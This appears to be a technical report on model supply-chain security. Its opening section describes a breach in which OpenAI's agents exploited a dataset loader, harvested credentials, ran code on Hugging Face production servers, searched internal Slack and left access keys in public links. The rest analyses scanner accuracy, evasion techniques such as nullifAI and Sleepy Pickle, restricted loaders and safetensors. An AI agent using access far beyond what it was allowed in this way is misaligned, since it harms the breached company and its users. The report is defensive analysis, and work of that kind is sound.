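*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading too much into the findings that there was no bulk copying and no malicious release. Some data still left the company, and the intruders had write access.

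In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had stored in public links. The material included Hugging Face access keys and had been online for more than two months. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what its own investigation had found, and said it had revoked the keys in July. It hadn't known about these links. The same investigation found that the agents had searched the company's internal Slack messages.

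OpenAI reported in August that its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and had full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The timeline's eleven nodes are only those the intruders controlled completely, so the larger figure may include servers where they could only run code inside a pod.

### How the account changed

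Hugging Face published its first disclosure within days of stopping the attack, and later findings changed several parts of it.

| Subject | Disclosure of 16 July | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Two ways to run code | One way to read files, followed by one way to run code |
| Duration | Lateral movement over a weekend | About four and a half days in total, with about two and a half inside Hugging Face |
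| Customer data | Assessment still under way | Access to five datasets |
| Software supply chain | Published packages and images clean | The same, but the intruders had write access to some internal repositories |
| Intruders | AI agents running on an unknown model | OpenAI's agents |

The change in the first row matters most for anyone who runs a similar worker. The timeline shows that the worker's secrets were exposed before the intruders ran any code there, so a sandbox that blocked new code but let the loader read local files would not have protected those secrets. A team that read only the first disclosure might have concentrated on preventing code execution.

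Hugging Face also corrected the timeline after publishing it. It had first described the five datasets more firmly as containing the test answers, but now says only that they appeared to be connected. Some summaries, including those by noze and Elastic, still present the original claim as fact.

### Whether the flaw or the permissions did more damage

Delinea blames the escalation on the permissions. It counts twelve steps and says the intruders read credentials in ten of them. In the other two, they created new tokens from credentials they had already read. In Delinea's view, the intruders never had to defeat a login check because they kept finding valid keys.

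The figure of ten doesn't match Delinea's own labels, which mark only four of the twelve steps as reads. Of the other eight, four use a credential, two create tokens, one uploads the dataset and one executes code in the worker. Delinea also sells credential-management products, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise credentials.

The twelve steps also leave out the creation of the privileged pod, although Delinea discusses it elsewhere in the article. To create the pod, the intruders had to steal only the storage driver's token, because the cluster's rules allowed the driver to create pods anywhere. trackr.live argues that this permission was the most damaging mistake in the incident.

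Correcting the list strengthens Delinea's main argument, even though it weakens the count. Once the intruders could run code in one pod, they reached several clusters mainly by using valid credentials and overly broad permissions, and they rarely needed another software flaw.

The controls that held point the same way. The intruders had the same skills and the same starting point throughout, but they made no progress where Hugging Face had limited access properly:

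- The node's cloud account had no permission to change cloud resources, and the cloud provider denied every request to do so.
- The stores for credentials and cluster keys denied 84 operations.
- The hub's main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses, and two attempts to reach it timed out.

The cloud requests are weaker evidence than the other two. The intruders sent the destructive ones as dry runs, which test whether an account has permission without making the change, so they wouldn't have caused any damage even if the permissions had been broader. An intruder who wanted to destroy data might also have tried harder to get around the restrictions.

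The flaws in the dataset loader would have given the intruders less access if the worker had held no secrets and been unable to reach the metadata service. The first step would have revealed some source code, and the second would have let them run code in one pod and perhaps interfere with the datasets it was processing. They would have needed another flaw to get any further.

If the loader had been sound but the permissions the same, the intruders would have lost the way in that they used, though they might have found another. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, an agent found Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online on 10 July, and the agents later used them in the attack. The credentials don't seem to have been enough by themselves, because the agents combined them with software vulnerabilities to run code.

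The attack as it happened required the loader's flaws, but the worker's permissions probably contributed more to the damage. The artifact didn't have to be a dataset. If the same worker had opened a malicious pickle file, the file's code could have read the same secrets and contacted the same metadata service.

The broad permissions also made the clean-up much larger. Besides fixing the flaws in the loader, Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the intruders had never entered. It shut down and began rebuilding the service that had shared one credential across clusters. As a precaution, it also wiped and rebuilt one of its core clusters.

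## How model scanners work and what they miss

A scanner inspects a model artifact before anyone loads it and labels it safe or suspicious. In published tests, scanners miss some malicious files and flag many harmless ones. Because malicious files are rare on a model hub, even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms.

### Kinds of scanner

Static scanners read a file without running it. For a pickle, they usually find the functions the file would import and check them against a fixed list. Protect AI's ModelScan uses a denylist, which forbids certain functions and permits all others. Trail of Bits' Fickling uses an allowlist, which permits certain functions and treats everything else as unsafe. PickleScan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

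These tools classify a function mainly by its name. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that also checks how the file uses the function. The tool works through the pickle's instructions without running the risky ones, then uses a language model to classify the remaining steps as normal loading or an attack.

Dynamic scanners load the file in isolation and monitor what it does. ModelTracer raises an alert if loading starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduced ModelShield, which records the model's requests to the operating system and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. One pattern is reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. ModelShield also runs the model on a made-up input, because some payloads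 run only when the model makes a prediction.

General antivirus programs such as ClamAV look for signatures of known malware. They weren't designed to interpret pickle instructions.

Some scanners are classifiers trained on labelled examples. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) calculates what percentage of a file's instructions are of each type and classifies the file from those percentages alone, ignoring which functions the file calls.

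### What Hugging Face's users see

Hugging Face runs ClamAV, PickleScan and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Code inside a weights file isn't always malicious, so JFrog's tool analyses the code to reduce false alarms (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). VirusTotal (2025), which combines the results of many antivirus engines, announced a collaboration with Hugging Face in October 2025.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every change to a repository triggers a malware scan. Each file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge, and the repository shows a warning if any file is unsafe. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face also highlights suspicious imports in pickle files.

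People who download models through a program may never see the scan results. In 2024 Protect AI found that loading a flagged model from code produced no warning.

Qin and colleagues looked at the labels on pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them harmless. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. With a third of the files marked "caution", users may well learn to ignore that label.

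Another 685 pickle files had no valid result. The researchers found nothing malicious in those either, but the site's users couldn't have known that. The gap was wider in 2024, when Casey and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in formats that can run code. Most of those files were presumably harmless, so the figure measures the scan's coverage of risky formats rather than the number of attacks it missed.

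A clean result also covers only what the scanners look for. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with malicious chat templates, Hugging Face's scan completed without raising a warning.

### Measured accuracy

Kellas and colleagues assembled a dataset that several later studies reused. It contains 252 benign models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, two of which they made themselves. The table shows how often each tool was wrong on this dataset. Ohayon and colleagues count 255 benign and 82 malicious files in it, so their percentages are based on slightly different totals.

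| Tool | Kind | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static, denylist | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelScan | Static, denylist | Ohayon and colleagues | 0% | 100% |
| PickleScan | Static, both lists | Ali and Case | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| PickleScan | Static, both lists | Ohayon and colleagues | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Fickling | Static, allowlist | Ali and Case | 97.6% | 100% |
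| Fickling | Static, allowlist | Ohayon and colleagues | 11.8% | 42.9% |
| ClamAV | Antivirus | Ohayon and colleagues | 73.2% | 0.9% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus | Ohayon and colleagues | 92.3% | 7.2% |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | Ali and Case | 44.0% | 0% |
| SafePickle, trained on other data | Classifier | Ohayon and colleagues | 7.0% | 39.2% |

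Antivirus software did badly at finding malicious models, but the test put VirusTotal at a disadvantage. The researchers looked up each file's checksum instead of uploading the file, so VirusTotal could flag only files that somebody had already submitted.

The two dynamic tools raised no false alarms but missed nearly half of the malicious files. Ali and Case examined each of ModelShield's 37 misses. In 23 cases the payload ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Nine payloads needed software or an operating system that the test machine didn't have, and four didn't run properly because of errors or missing files. The last file contained no payload, and Qin and colleagues also concluded that it was mislabeled.

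Much of ModelShield's miss rate therefore depends on whether a harmless proof of concept counts as malicious. A hub has good reason to flag one, since the harmless command is easy to replace with a harmful one. But the miss rate is weak evidence of how often ModelShield would miss a working attack. A more serious weakness is that both ModelShield and ModelTracer can miss a payload that runs only on a certain date or input.

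SafePickle did much better on files similar to its training data. On the researchers' own collection of 648 benign and 79 malicious files, its best version found 87.5% of the malicious files and flagged 3.1% of the benign ones. When they trained it on that collection and tested it on the dataset from Kellas and colleagues, it flagged 39.2% of the benign files. Different libraries produce different mixes of instructions, so the classifier had probably learned what was normal for its training files rather than for models in general.

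The paper's main comparison uses F1, a score that combines missed files and false alarms. SafePickle scores 90.01% and the best existing scanner 62.75%, but the two scores don't seem comparable. SafePickle's published error rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 benign files, with 14 detections and four false alarms. That gives an F1 of about 82% for detecting malicious files, the measure the paper appears to use for PickleScan. Averaging this with the F1 for benign files gives 90.01%. SafePickle still scores higher, but with only 16 malicious files, one file changes its detection rate by about six percentage points.

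### Why the same tool gets different results

ModelScan flagged 6.3% of the benign files in a test by Kellas and colleagues and all of the benign files in a test by Ohayon and colleagues. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as malicious if ModelScan reported any issue, which may explain much of the difference. The lower figure is more credible because Ali and Case repeated that test and got the same counts.

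Fickling's results vary even more between studies. Ali and Case report that it crashed on some files, couldn't open PyTorch's archives, and detected only two malicious files in their test. Qin and colleagues count unfinished scans separately and calculate error rates only from completed scans. By that method, Fickling missed 1.2% of the malicious files in their larger benchmark but flagged 99.5% of the benign ones.

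Error rates that leave out unfinished scans can make a tool look better than it would be in use. In the same benchmark, ModelScan missed 8.4% of the malicious files and flagged 4.9% of the benign ones, but it finished scanning only 79.3% of all files. A company using it would still have to decide what to do with any files it failed to scan.

A scanner's measured false-positive rate also depends on which benign models are tested. PickleScan flagged 28.7% of the benign files in this benchmark, more than four times its rate on the older dataset. The benchmark includes the 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe", but they make up only about 2% of its 959 benign files, so most of the increase must come from the other models.

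DITTO detected all 92 malicious files in the benchmark and flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. Its designers built the benchmark themselves, so an independent test might be less favourable. DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. It missed 24 malicious files, mostly simple proofs of concept, when the researchers replaced their usual model with GPT-4.1-nano, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

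### The nullifAI case

In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe. Each contained a reverse shell. The company called the technique nullifAI.

The damaged part of the pickle data in both models came after the payload. PickleScan checked whether a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so when it reached the damage, it reported an error without warning about the functions earlier in the file. Python's loader doesn't check the whole file first, so it ran the payload before it reached the damage and stopped.

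ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless file that wrote a short text to disk. PickleScan flagged the intact version. After the researchers damaged the file near its end, PickleScan reported only an error. Loading the damaged file also caused an error, but only after it had written the text to disk.

The two models were also in an unusual archive format that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan didn't flag them. The format also means a victim would have had to unpack or load the files some other way. The company thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an active attack.

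ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan so it can identify threats in damaged pickle files.

The change fixed this mismatch, but any difference between how a scanner and a loader read a file can cause the same problem. A scanner has to find the same pickle data as the loader and interpret it in the same order. It also has to treat errors as suspicious, because a failed scan doesn't show that the file is harmless.

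A scanner with its own code for opening files is hard to maintain, because machine-learning libraries use many archive and compression formats and their developers keep changing how the libraries load them. DITTO avoids some of this work by letting the real library open the file, then intercepting the pickle data before Python can run it. It completed scans of all 1,051 files in the benchmark. The user still has to choose the right library, because a file's extension doesn't always show which one will load it.

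### Why denylists stay incomplete

A denylist has to name every function that an attacker could use. Many functions in Python's large standard library can run code indirectly during ordinary tasks. The machine that loads a model usually has dozens of other packages installed, each with its own functions. New versions add more functions, and the list's maintainer may not know which packages a user has.

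Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious files that ModelScan missed. Five used functions that weren't on its denylist. Three loaded another payload only when they ran, so the dangerous function wasn't visible in the file that ModelScan read.

Adding more functions to the list causes false alarms, because legitimate models use some of the same functions. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO models use it to fetch the method that makes predictions. In Ali and Case's test, ModelScan and PickleScan each flagged 16 benign files, and ModelScan's false alarms came from having getattr on its list. Removing it would let attackers use getattr freely.

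An allowlist doesn't need to name any dangerous functions, but it has to include everything that legitimate models use. Fickling permits only a few of Python's built-in functions by default, so it flags nearly every real model.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can get past model scanners. Liu and colleagues published PickleCloak in August 2025, and Ohayon and colleagues report that it produced more than 20 malicious files that existing scanners failed to classify correctly. *ShadowPickle* (2026) presents more pickle attacks that evade scanners.

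Before uploading a file, attackers can also run the public scanners on it and change it until it passes. Published detection rates for old files therefore tend to overstate how well a scanner will do against someone trying to evade it. *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, from the scanner vendor JFrog, warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face aren't malicious and that some malicious models aren't marked.

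### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hub scans the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Hugging Face held in November 2026, and five are malicious, the number Düzgün found. Assume the scanner detects all five and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless repositories.

- **Real alerts:** 5
- **False alarms:** 1% of 226,305, or about 2,263
- **Share of alerts that are real:** 5 ÷ (5 + 2,263), or about 0.2%

A reviewer would have to check about 450 alerts for each malicious repository. For half of the alerts to be real, the scanner could flag only about one harmless repository in 45,000.

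The number of repositories is measured, but the perfect detection and the 1% false-positive rate are assumptions. None of these studies measured a false-positive rate for GGUF files, and the rates in the table above are for pickle files. The five malicious repositories are only those that one scan found. If there were 50, about 2% of the alerts would be real.

Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 recent models from Hugging Face, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. Manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, or 1.4% of the flagged models. Removing every flagged model would have deleted 557 legitimate models along with those eight.

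Hugging Face's own totals probably include many false alarms too. By April 2025 Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on the hub, according to Digregorio and colleagues. MalHug found only 91 malicious models. The two systems scan for different things, but a gap this large suggests most of Protect AI's reports were about risky features in harmless models.

### What scanners are good for

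Static scanning is fast. In tests by Ali and Case, PickleScan took a median of 0.07 seconds per model and ModelScan took 2.3 seconds. ModelShield took 12.3 seconds, not counting the download. At about 4,900 models a day, one copy of ModelShield would need nearly two years to scan every repository on Hugging Face, although a hub could run many copies at once.

Many attackers copy a published example or reuse their own payload, and scanners are good at finding these. PickleScan detected 79 of the 84 malicious files in the older dataset. Evading PickleScan takes more work, and some attackers won't bother or won't know how.

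Scanning also helps after somebody discovers an attack. Once researchers have described a malicious file, a hub can search its whole collection for copies and block new uploads of them. A checksum can identify these copies, as it did for the malicious GGUF file on Ollama. New attacks can also be detected quickly. In 2026 ModelShield detected a fake Llama model three hours after its upload, and Hugging Face disabled the model after Ali and Case reported it.

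A hub can also use a fast scanner to choose files for a slower one. At ModelShield's average speed, checking the 565 flagged models would take less than three hours, compared with about two days for all 10,000. But ModelShield detected only five of the eight malicious models among the 565. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their payloads ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing else that ModelShield classifies as harmful. A hub that treated ModelShield's result as final would have cleared all three.

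## Restricted loaders and data-only formats

A scanner helps only if it recognises an attack, but developers can instead limit what any file can do while it loads. A restricted loader still reads pickle files but lets them use only the callables on an allowlist. A data-only format, such as safetensors, has no instruction for calling anything. Restricted loaders work with existing pickle files, while switching to a data-only format requires saving the model again.

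### How PyTorch's weights-only mode works

PyTorch's restricted loader is the weights-only mode of `torch.load`, introduced in version 1.13 in November 2022. The description of the original code change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, lists what a file loaded this way could contain: numbers, text and other simple values; lists, tuples and dictionaries; and PyTorch's own array classes. These are enough to rebuild an ordinary set of weights.

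With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch reads the file with its own unpickler, which stops with an error if the file names a callable that isn't on the allowlist. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the unpickler also can't import anything new while it reads a file. A pickle that calls `len` on "abc" would fail, although the call is harmless, because `len` isn't needed to rebuild weights and so isn't on the allowlist.

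Users can add names to the allowlist, either for the whole program or for one part of it. A PyTorch function lists the names in a checkpoint that aren't yet on the allowlist. It reads the file without running it, so it misses types that appear only during loading, such as some of NumPy's number types. A user who has allowed every name the function lists may therefore still get an error.

PyTorch's developers tell users to allow a function only if they trust it. This can be hard to judge, because the file supplies the arguments, and a function that is safe with one argument may be dangerous with another. An allowlist also depends on the integrity of the modules it names, because it checks only names, and the machine runs whatever code is installed under them.

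The mode was off by default for its first two years. PyTorch's developers began warning users in version 2.4 that this would change, switched the default in test builds in November 2024 and released the new default in version 2.6. In the release announcement, they described the change as an important security improvement that would break compatibility with older code.

### Why libraries switch it off

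Some libraries save more than weights, and their models fail to load in PyTorch's weights-only mode. Models from Flair, a text-analysis library, use callables outside PyTorch's allowlist, so Flair's developers turned the mode off inside the function that loads a model. Kellas and colleagues point to a Flair model with more than a million downloads. Someone who follows its instructions never calls torch.load directly and may not know that the protection is missing.

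Developers can turn off PyTorch's weights-only mode with very little work. In March 2025, gimdonghui (2025), in *Fix*, changed two lines of a text-to-speech program to make it compatible with PyTorch 2.6, adding the setting that disables the mode. By contrast, onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* describes a change that turns the mode on in two scripts from ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running ONNX models.

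PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the restricted mode off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object, but its security policy forbids this for untrusted files. A user can follow both only if they know where the old checkpoint came from. The error message repeats the condition about trust, but also says that turning the mode off "will likely succeed".

An administrator can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 to turn on weights-only mode for every call to `torch.load`, including calls in libraries that explicitly turn it off. Loading a Flair model would then raise an error.

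### Two flaws in the mode

Before PyTorch 2.6.0, a malicious file could run code even with the restricted loading mode on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the flaw's publication date as 18 April 2025, after the fixed version had come out. In the advisory, OSV's *PyTorch*, the person who reported the flaw notes that PyTorch's official documentation had treated the mode as safe. Users who turned it on therefore had good reason to think they were protected.

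A question on PyTorch's developer forum links the fix to a change that stops torch.load from passing TorchScript files to their separate loader when weights-only mode is on. If that was the cause, the file went to a loader that didn't use the allowlist, so the allowlist itself didn't approve anything it should have refused. The Diffusers flaws of 2026 were similar because a sound check covered only some of the code paths to the dangerous step.

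The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted pickle machine, which accepted instructions for filling a dictionary when the object wasn't a dictionary and didn't properly compare an array's declared size with the data in the file. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, a malicious checkpoint could exploit these mistakes to corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. An allowlist doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the file doesn't have to name a forbidden function.

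The flaw became public on 27 January 2026. GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reports that three days later the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as packaged in two Debian releases, as vulnerable, so advice to use "2.6 or later" is out of date.

| PyTorch version | Weights-only mode by default | Known flaws in the mode |
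|---|---|---|
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | Off | CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2026-24747 |
| 2.6.0 until 2.10.0 | On | CVE-2026-24747 |
| 2.10.0 and later | On | Neither of these two |

PyTorch's developers say its restricted loading mode doesn't protect against files that exhaust the machine's memory or processor, and that further memory corruption may be possible. A file can also load correctly and cause trouble later, for example if it contains positions outside an array and the user's program then writes to them. The security policy calls the mode "secure to our knowledge" but says it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors.

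### How PickleBall writes an allowlist for each library

PyTorch uses the same allowlist for every model unless the user changes it. PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate allowlist, called a policy, for each library's models. A Flair model, for example, is an object of a class defined in Flair, so Flair's source code shows which callables a file needs to rebuild the model. PickleBall does not need the training program, which publishers rarely share.

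PickleBall keeps one list of callables that a file may import and a shorter list of those it may also call. It fills them as follows:

1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class has a \_\_reduce\_\_ method.
3. If so, it adds the callable that the method returns to both lists, and it puts the types of the callable's arguments and of any other saved data in the queue.
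4. If not, it adds the class to the import list only, and it puts the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes in the queue.
5. It repeats this until the queue is empty. No class can enter the queue twice, so the process always ends.

In the small library whose Tensor objects read their weights from a file, the Model class has no \_\_reduce\_\_ method, so Model goes on the import list. Model has an attribute of type Tensor, so Tensor goes in the queue. Tensor's \_\_reduce\_\_ method returns the function that reads weights, which goes on both lists. A file that named a function for running operating-system commands would fail to load, because nothing in the library leads to that function.

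A file can refer to a class on the import list or create an empty instance of it, but can't call it in any other way. For the YOLOv11 library, PickleBall allowed 1,816 imports and only 61 calls. The models used 63 imports and 11 calls, so the policy was looser than they needed. PickleBall also prevents a file from giving one callable the name of another, which would bypass the separation between the lists.

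### Delaying errors until they matter

Python lets a program add attributes to an object at any time, so the source code doesn't always show everything a saved model contains. For example, some libraries attach details of the training run, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusted the weights). A policy that omits these attributes would reject harmless models.

When a file names a callable that isn't on the import list, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder in the model and continues loading. The placeholder's only code raises an error if anything later tries to use it, so an attacker gains nothing from it. A placeholder that replaces training details may never be used, because predictions often don't depend on those details.

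This helped most with Flair. Its models referenced 17 callables that the policy had missed, but 17 of the 18 models still worked. To check that the placeholders hadn't broken the models in less obvious ways, Kellas and colleagues ran the successfully loaded models from four libraries on larger test datasets. The results matched those from ordinary pickle loading, and no model accessed a placeholder.

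### What the test found

The researchers tested PickleBall on the dataset they had used to test the scanners, whose 252 benign models came from 16 libraries. They counted a benign model as a success if it loaded, completed a prediction and gave the same result as with ordinary pickle. PickleBall succeeded with 201 (79.8%), and weights-only mode loaded 157 (62.3%). Both blocked all 84 malicious files.

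The totals hide how uneven the results were:

| Library | Benign models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (image recognition) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

For each library, weights-only mode loaded either all of the models or none, so its overall score depends on how many models the researchers collected from each. With fewer YOLO models, the score would have been much higher. The results for each library are therefore more useful than the average to someone choosing a loader.

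PickleBall did poorly on YOLO models mainly because a policy might permit a class under its full name while the saved file used a shorter version of that name. This looks like a fixable engineering problem. MeloTTS is the only library where PickleBall did worse than weights-only mode. Two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but then opened another pickle while making a prediction, and that file contained a call the policy didn't allow.

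PickleBall added an average of 2.62%, and a median of 0.42 milliseconds, to the time spent unpickling with the version of pickle written in Python. Most programs use a faster version written in C, so the percentage slowdown would probably be larger for them. Producing a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and a library's developers would have to do it only when the code changed. The prototype isn't fully automatic, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the analysis would work.

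The perfect score on malicious files also calls for caution, because attackers made nearly all of those files for victims with no restricted loader. The files called functions that no sensible policy would permit. An attacker who knew the policy would try to do harm with the permitted calls, by choosing unusual arguments or combining several calls. In the small example library, the permitted function opens whatever file the pickle names, even if it isn't a file of weights. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall or weights-only mode, but leave open whether one is possible.

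### How a safetensors file works

Safetensors takes away the calls altogether. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* gives the whole layout, which has only three parts:

1. **Length.** The first eight bytes are a whole number, N, the size of the header.
2. **Header.** The next N bytes are JSON text that describes each array.
3. **Numbers.** The rest of the file is the arrays' values, one array after another.

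For each array, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where its values begin and end. Suppose an array has type F16, which uses two bytes per number, and shape 1 × 16 × 256. It contains 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes. If it comes first, its positions are 0 and 8,192. The loader can calculate the array's size from its type and shape and reject the file if the positions don't match.

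The header can also hold notes, but only as pairs of text strings, so if a publisher writes the name of a Python function there, the loader will treat it as text.

Several other rules limit what a malicious file can do. The header can't exceed 100 MB, so an attacker can't make the loader process an enormous piece of JSON. Arrays can't overlap, so a small file can't expand to fill the machine's memory. There also can't be gaps between arrays, which leaves no unused space for another program. The loader doesn't check the values in the arrays, so a file may contain infinities or "not a number" values.

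The library has about 400 lines of code by Hugging Face's count, compared with 210,000 for the HDF5 format, which makes it much easier to review. It is also fast, which gave people a reason to adopt it even if they weren't worried about security. Loading BLOOM, a large open language model, onto eight GPUs took 45 seconds instead of ten minutes.

### What the audit covered

In March 2023, two Trail of Bits consultants spent one week reviewing the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity. The reviewers rated three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and couldn't determine the severity of the tenth.

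The audit's most notable finding was that anyone could add data to the end of a safetensors file without making it invalid. The same file could then load as a safetensors model in one program and as a Keras model with a backdoor in another. The auditors demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that is also a ZIP archive of four such files. Hugging Face fixed the loader to reject extra data.

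Another medium-severity finding was that the multiplication used to check an array's size could overflow. With very large dimensions, the result could wrap around to a false size, which might then pass the check. The likely result was a crash, because the library is written in Rust, which checks for reads outside an array.

The auditors also worried that other software could read the same file differently. JSON's rules don't specify what a program should do when the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects such a file, but another program might use the first entry or the last, so two companies could load different weights from one file. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that a later version replace JSON and begin with a signature identifying the format. Hugging Face documented the rule against duplicates, but the current format still uses JSON and begins with the header's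 length.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. It reversed its fix for the other, which concerned empty arrays, because PyTorch produces such arrays and files containing them would have stopped loading.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution, but says that it is impossible to prove there are no flaws. Kellas and colleagues refer to "independent security audits" of the format, but their two references are the Trail of Bits report and the sponsors' article about it. The evidence is therefore one short review of a version from 2023. The library has since added number types smaller than a byte, which its developers call tricky to handle. Even so, a reviewer has far less to check in safetensors than in a pickle loader.

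The format does nothing about repository code, chat templates or poisoned weights.

### How much pickle remains

Kellas and colleagues measured which formats people use on Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last point there were 16,661 of these, and 44.9% contained at least one pickle file. Repositories with pickle and no alternative such as safetensors had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion.

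The researchers put the share of pickle-only models at 21%, although the 4,553 pickle-only repositories they list would be 27% of the total. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only in pickle format. More than 500 of the pickle-only models belonged to Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

The 44.9% figure probably overstates how many models need pickle for their weights. The researchers identified formats by file extension, and people who fine-tune a model often upload a small pickle of their training settings beside weights in safetensors. The 1.7 billion downloads are even harder to interpret because Transformers loads safetensors when both formats are available, so many of those users never loaded the pickle.

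To see how many models weights-only mode would reject, the researchers took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and managed to examine 1,426. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a callable outside the default allowlist. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the final month, up to a fifth of all downloads of pickle-only repositories. The 15.4% applies only to popular pickle-only repositories, and the rate for all models on the hub would be lower.

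Only 36 callables caused all these rejections, and a few from NumPy and Transformers caused most of them. PyTorch's developers might be able to make many of these models load by reviewing a few functions. The rest come from small libraries, each with its own classes.

In April 2026 Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format on the hub, with "tens of thousands" of models. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) presents the move as a way to make model distribution more secure. Neither gives the share of models that use pickle, so they don't show whether its use has declined since March 2025.

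The newer repositories that Qin and colleagues checked for scan labels held more than 9,500 pickle files, so people were still uploading them. One reason is that torch.save still writes pickle. Hugging Face and the PyTorch team are working on letting PyTorch save models as safetensors. This could matter more than any warning, since most people use the default format.

### Banning, containing or converting pickle

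A company that uses only well-known language models can ban pickle with little disruption. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 in safetensors. A ban is much more disruptive for a team that works on image recognition or speech, where popular libraries save whole Python objects. Engineers who need a model saved this way will ask for an exception, and if it lets them load the file with ordinary pickle, the original risk returns.

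Containing pickle suits such a team better. The team can force weights-only mode on with the environment variable, keep PyTorch at version 2.10 or later, and allow extra callables one library at a time. The variable affects only torch.load, so it doesn't protect programs that open joblib files or use Python's pickle module directly. Some additions to the allowlist are also risky, including getattr, which YOLO models need. PickleBall's policies would be more precise, and its designers hope that library developers will publish a policy with each release.

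Converting a model to safetensors removes the problem for everyone who uses the new file, but someone has to load the old one first. The auditors found that the safetensors conversion script loaded PyTorch files with no restrictions, so a malicious model could run code on the machine converting it. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt, but anyone who agreed was still at risk. HiddenLayer showed the danger of running such a script as a public service by taking over the hub's conversion bot.

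Converting with weights-only mode on avoids most of this danger. The mode loads ordinary checkpoints but rejects the models that most need converting. A developer has to load those with an unrestricted loader on an isolated machine that holds no secrets. Because safetensors can't store the Python objects in such models, the developer also has to rebuild the architecture from the library's code and copy the weights into it.

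A payload that runs while a pickle file is being converted to safetensors can also change the model. Trail of Bits' Sleepy Pickle technique alters weights in memory. If the converter then saves them, the resulting safetensors file is valid and contains no code, but its weights include the attacker's changes. Isolating the converter doesn't prevent this, but a restricted loader does if it blocks the payload. Obtaining safetensors weights directly from the original developer also prevents it.

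Publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting it, so existing programs continue to work. Meta's Llama 3.1 repository, for instance, includes a pickle copy of the weights. Any program that specifies the pickle file by name will still open it.

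## Signing, version pinning and isolation in deployment pipelines

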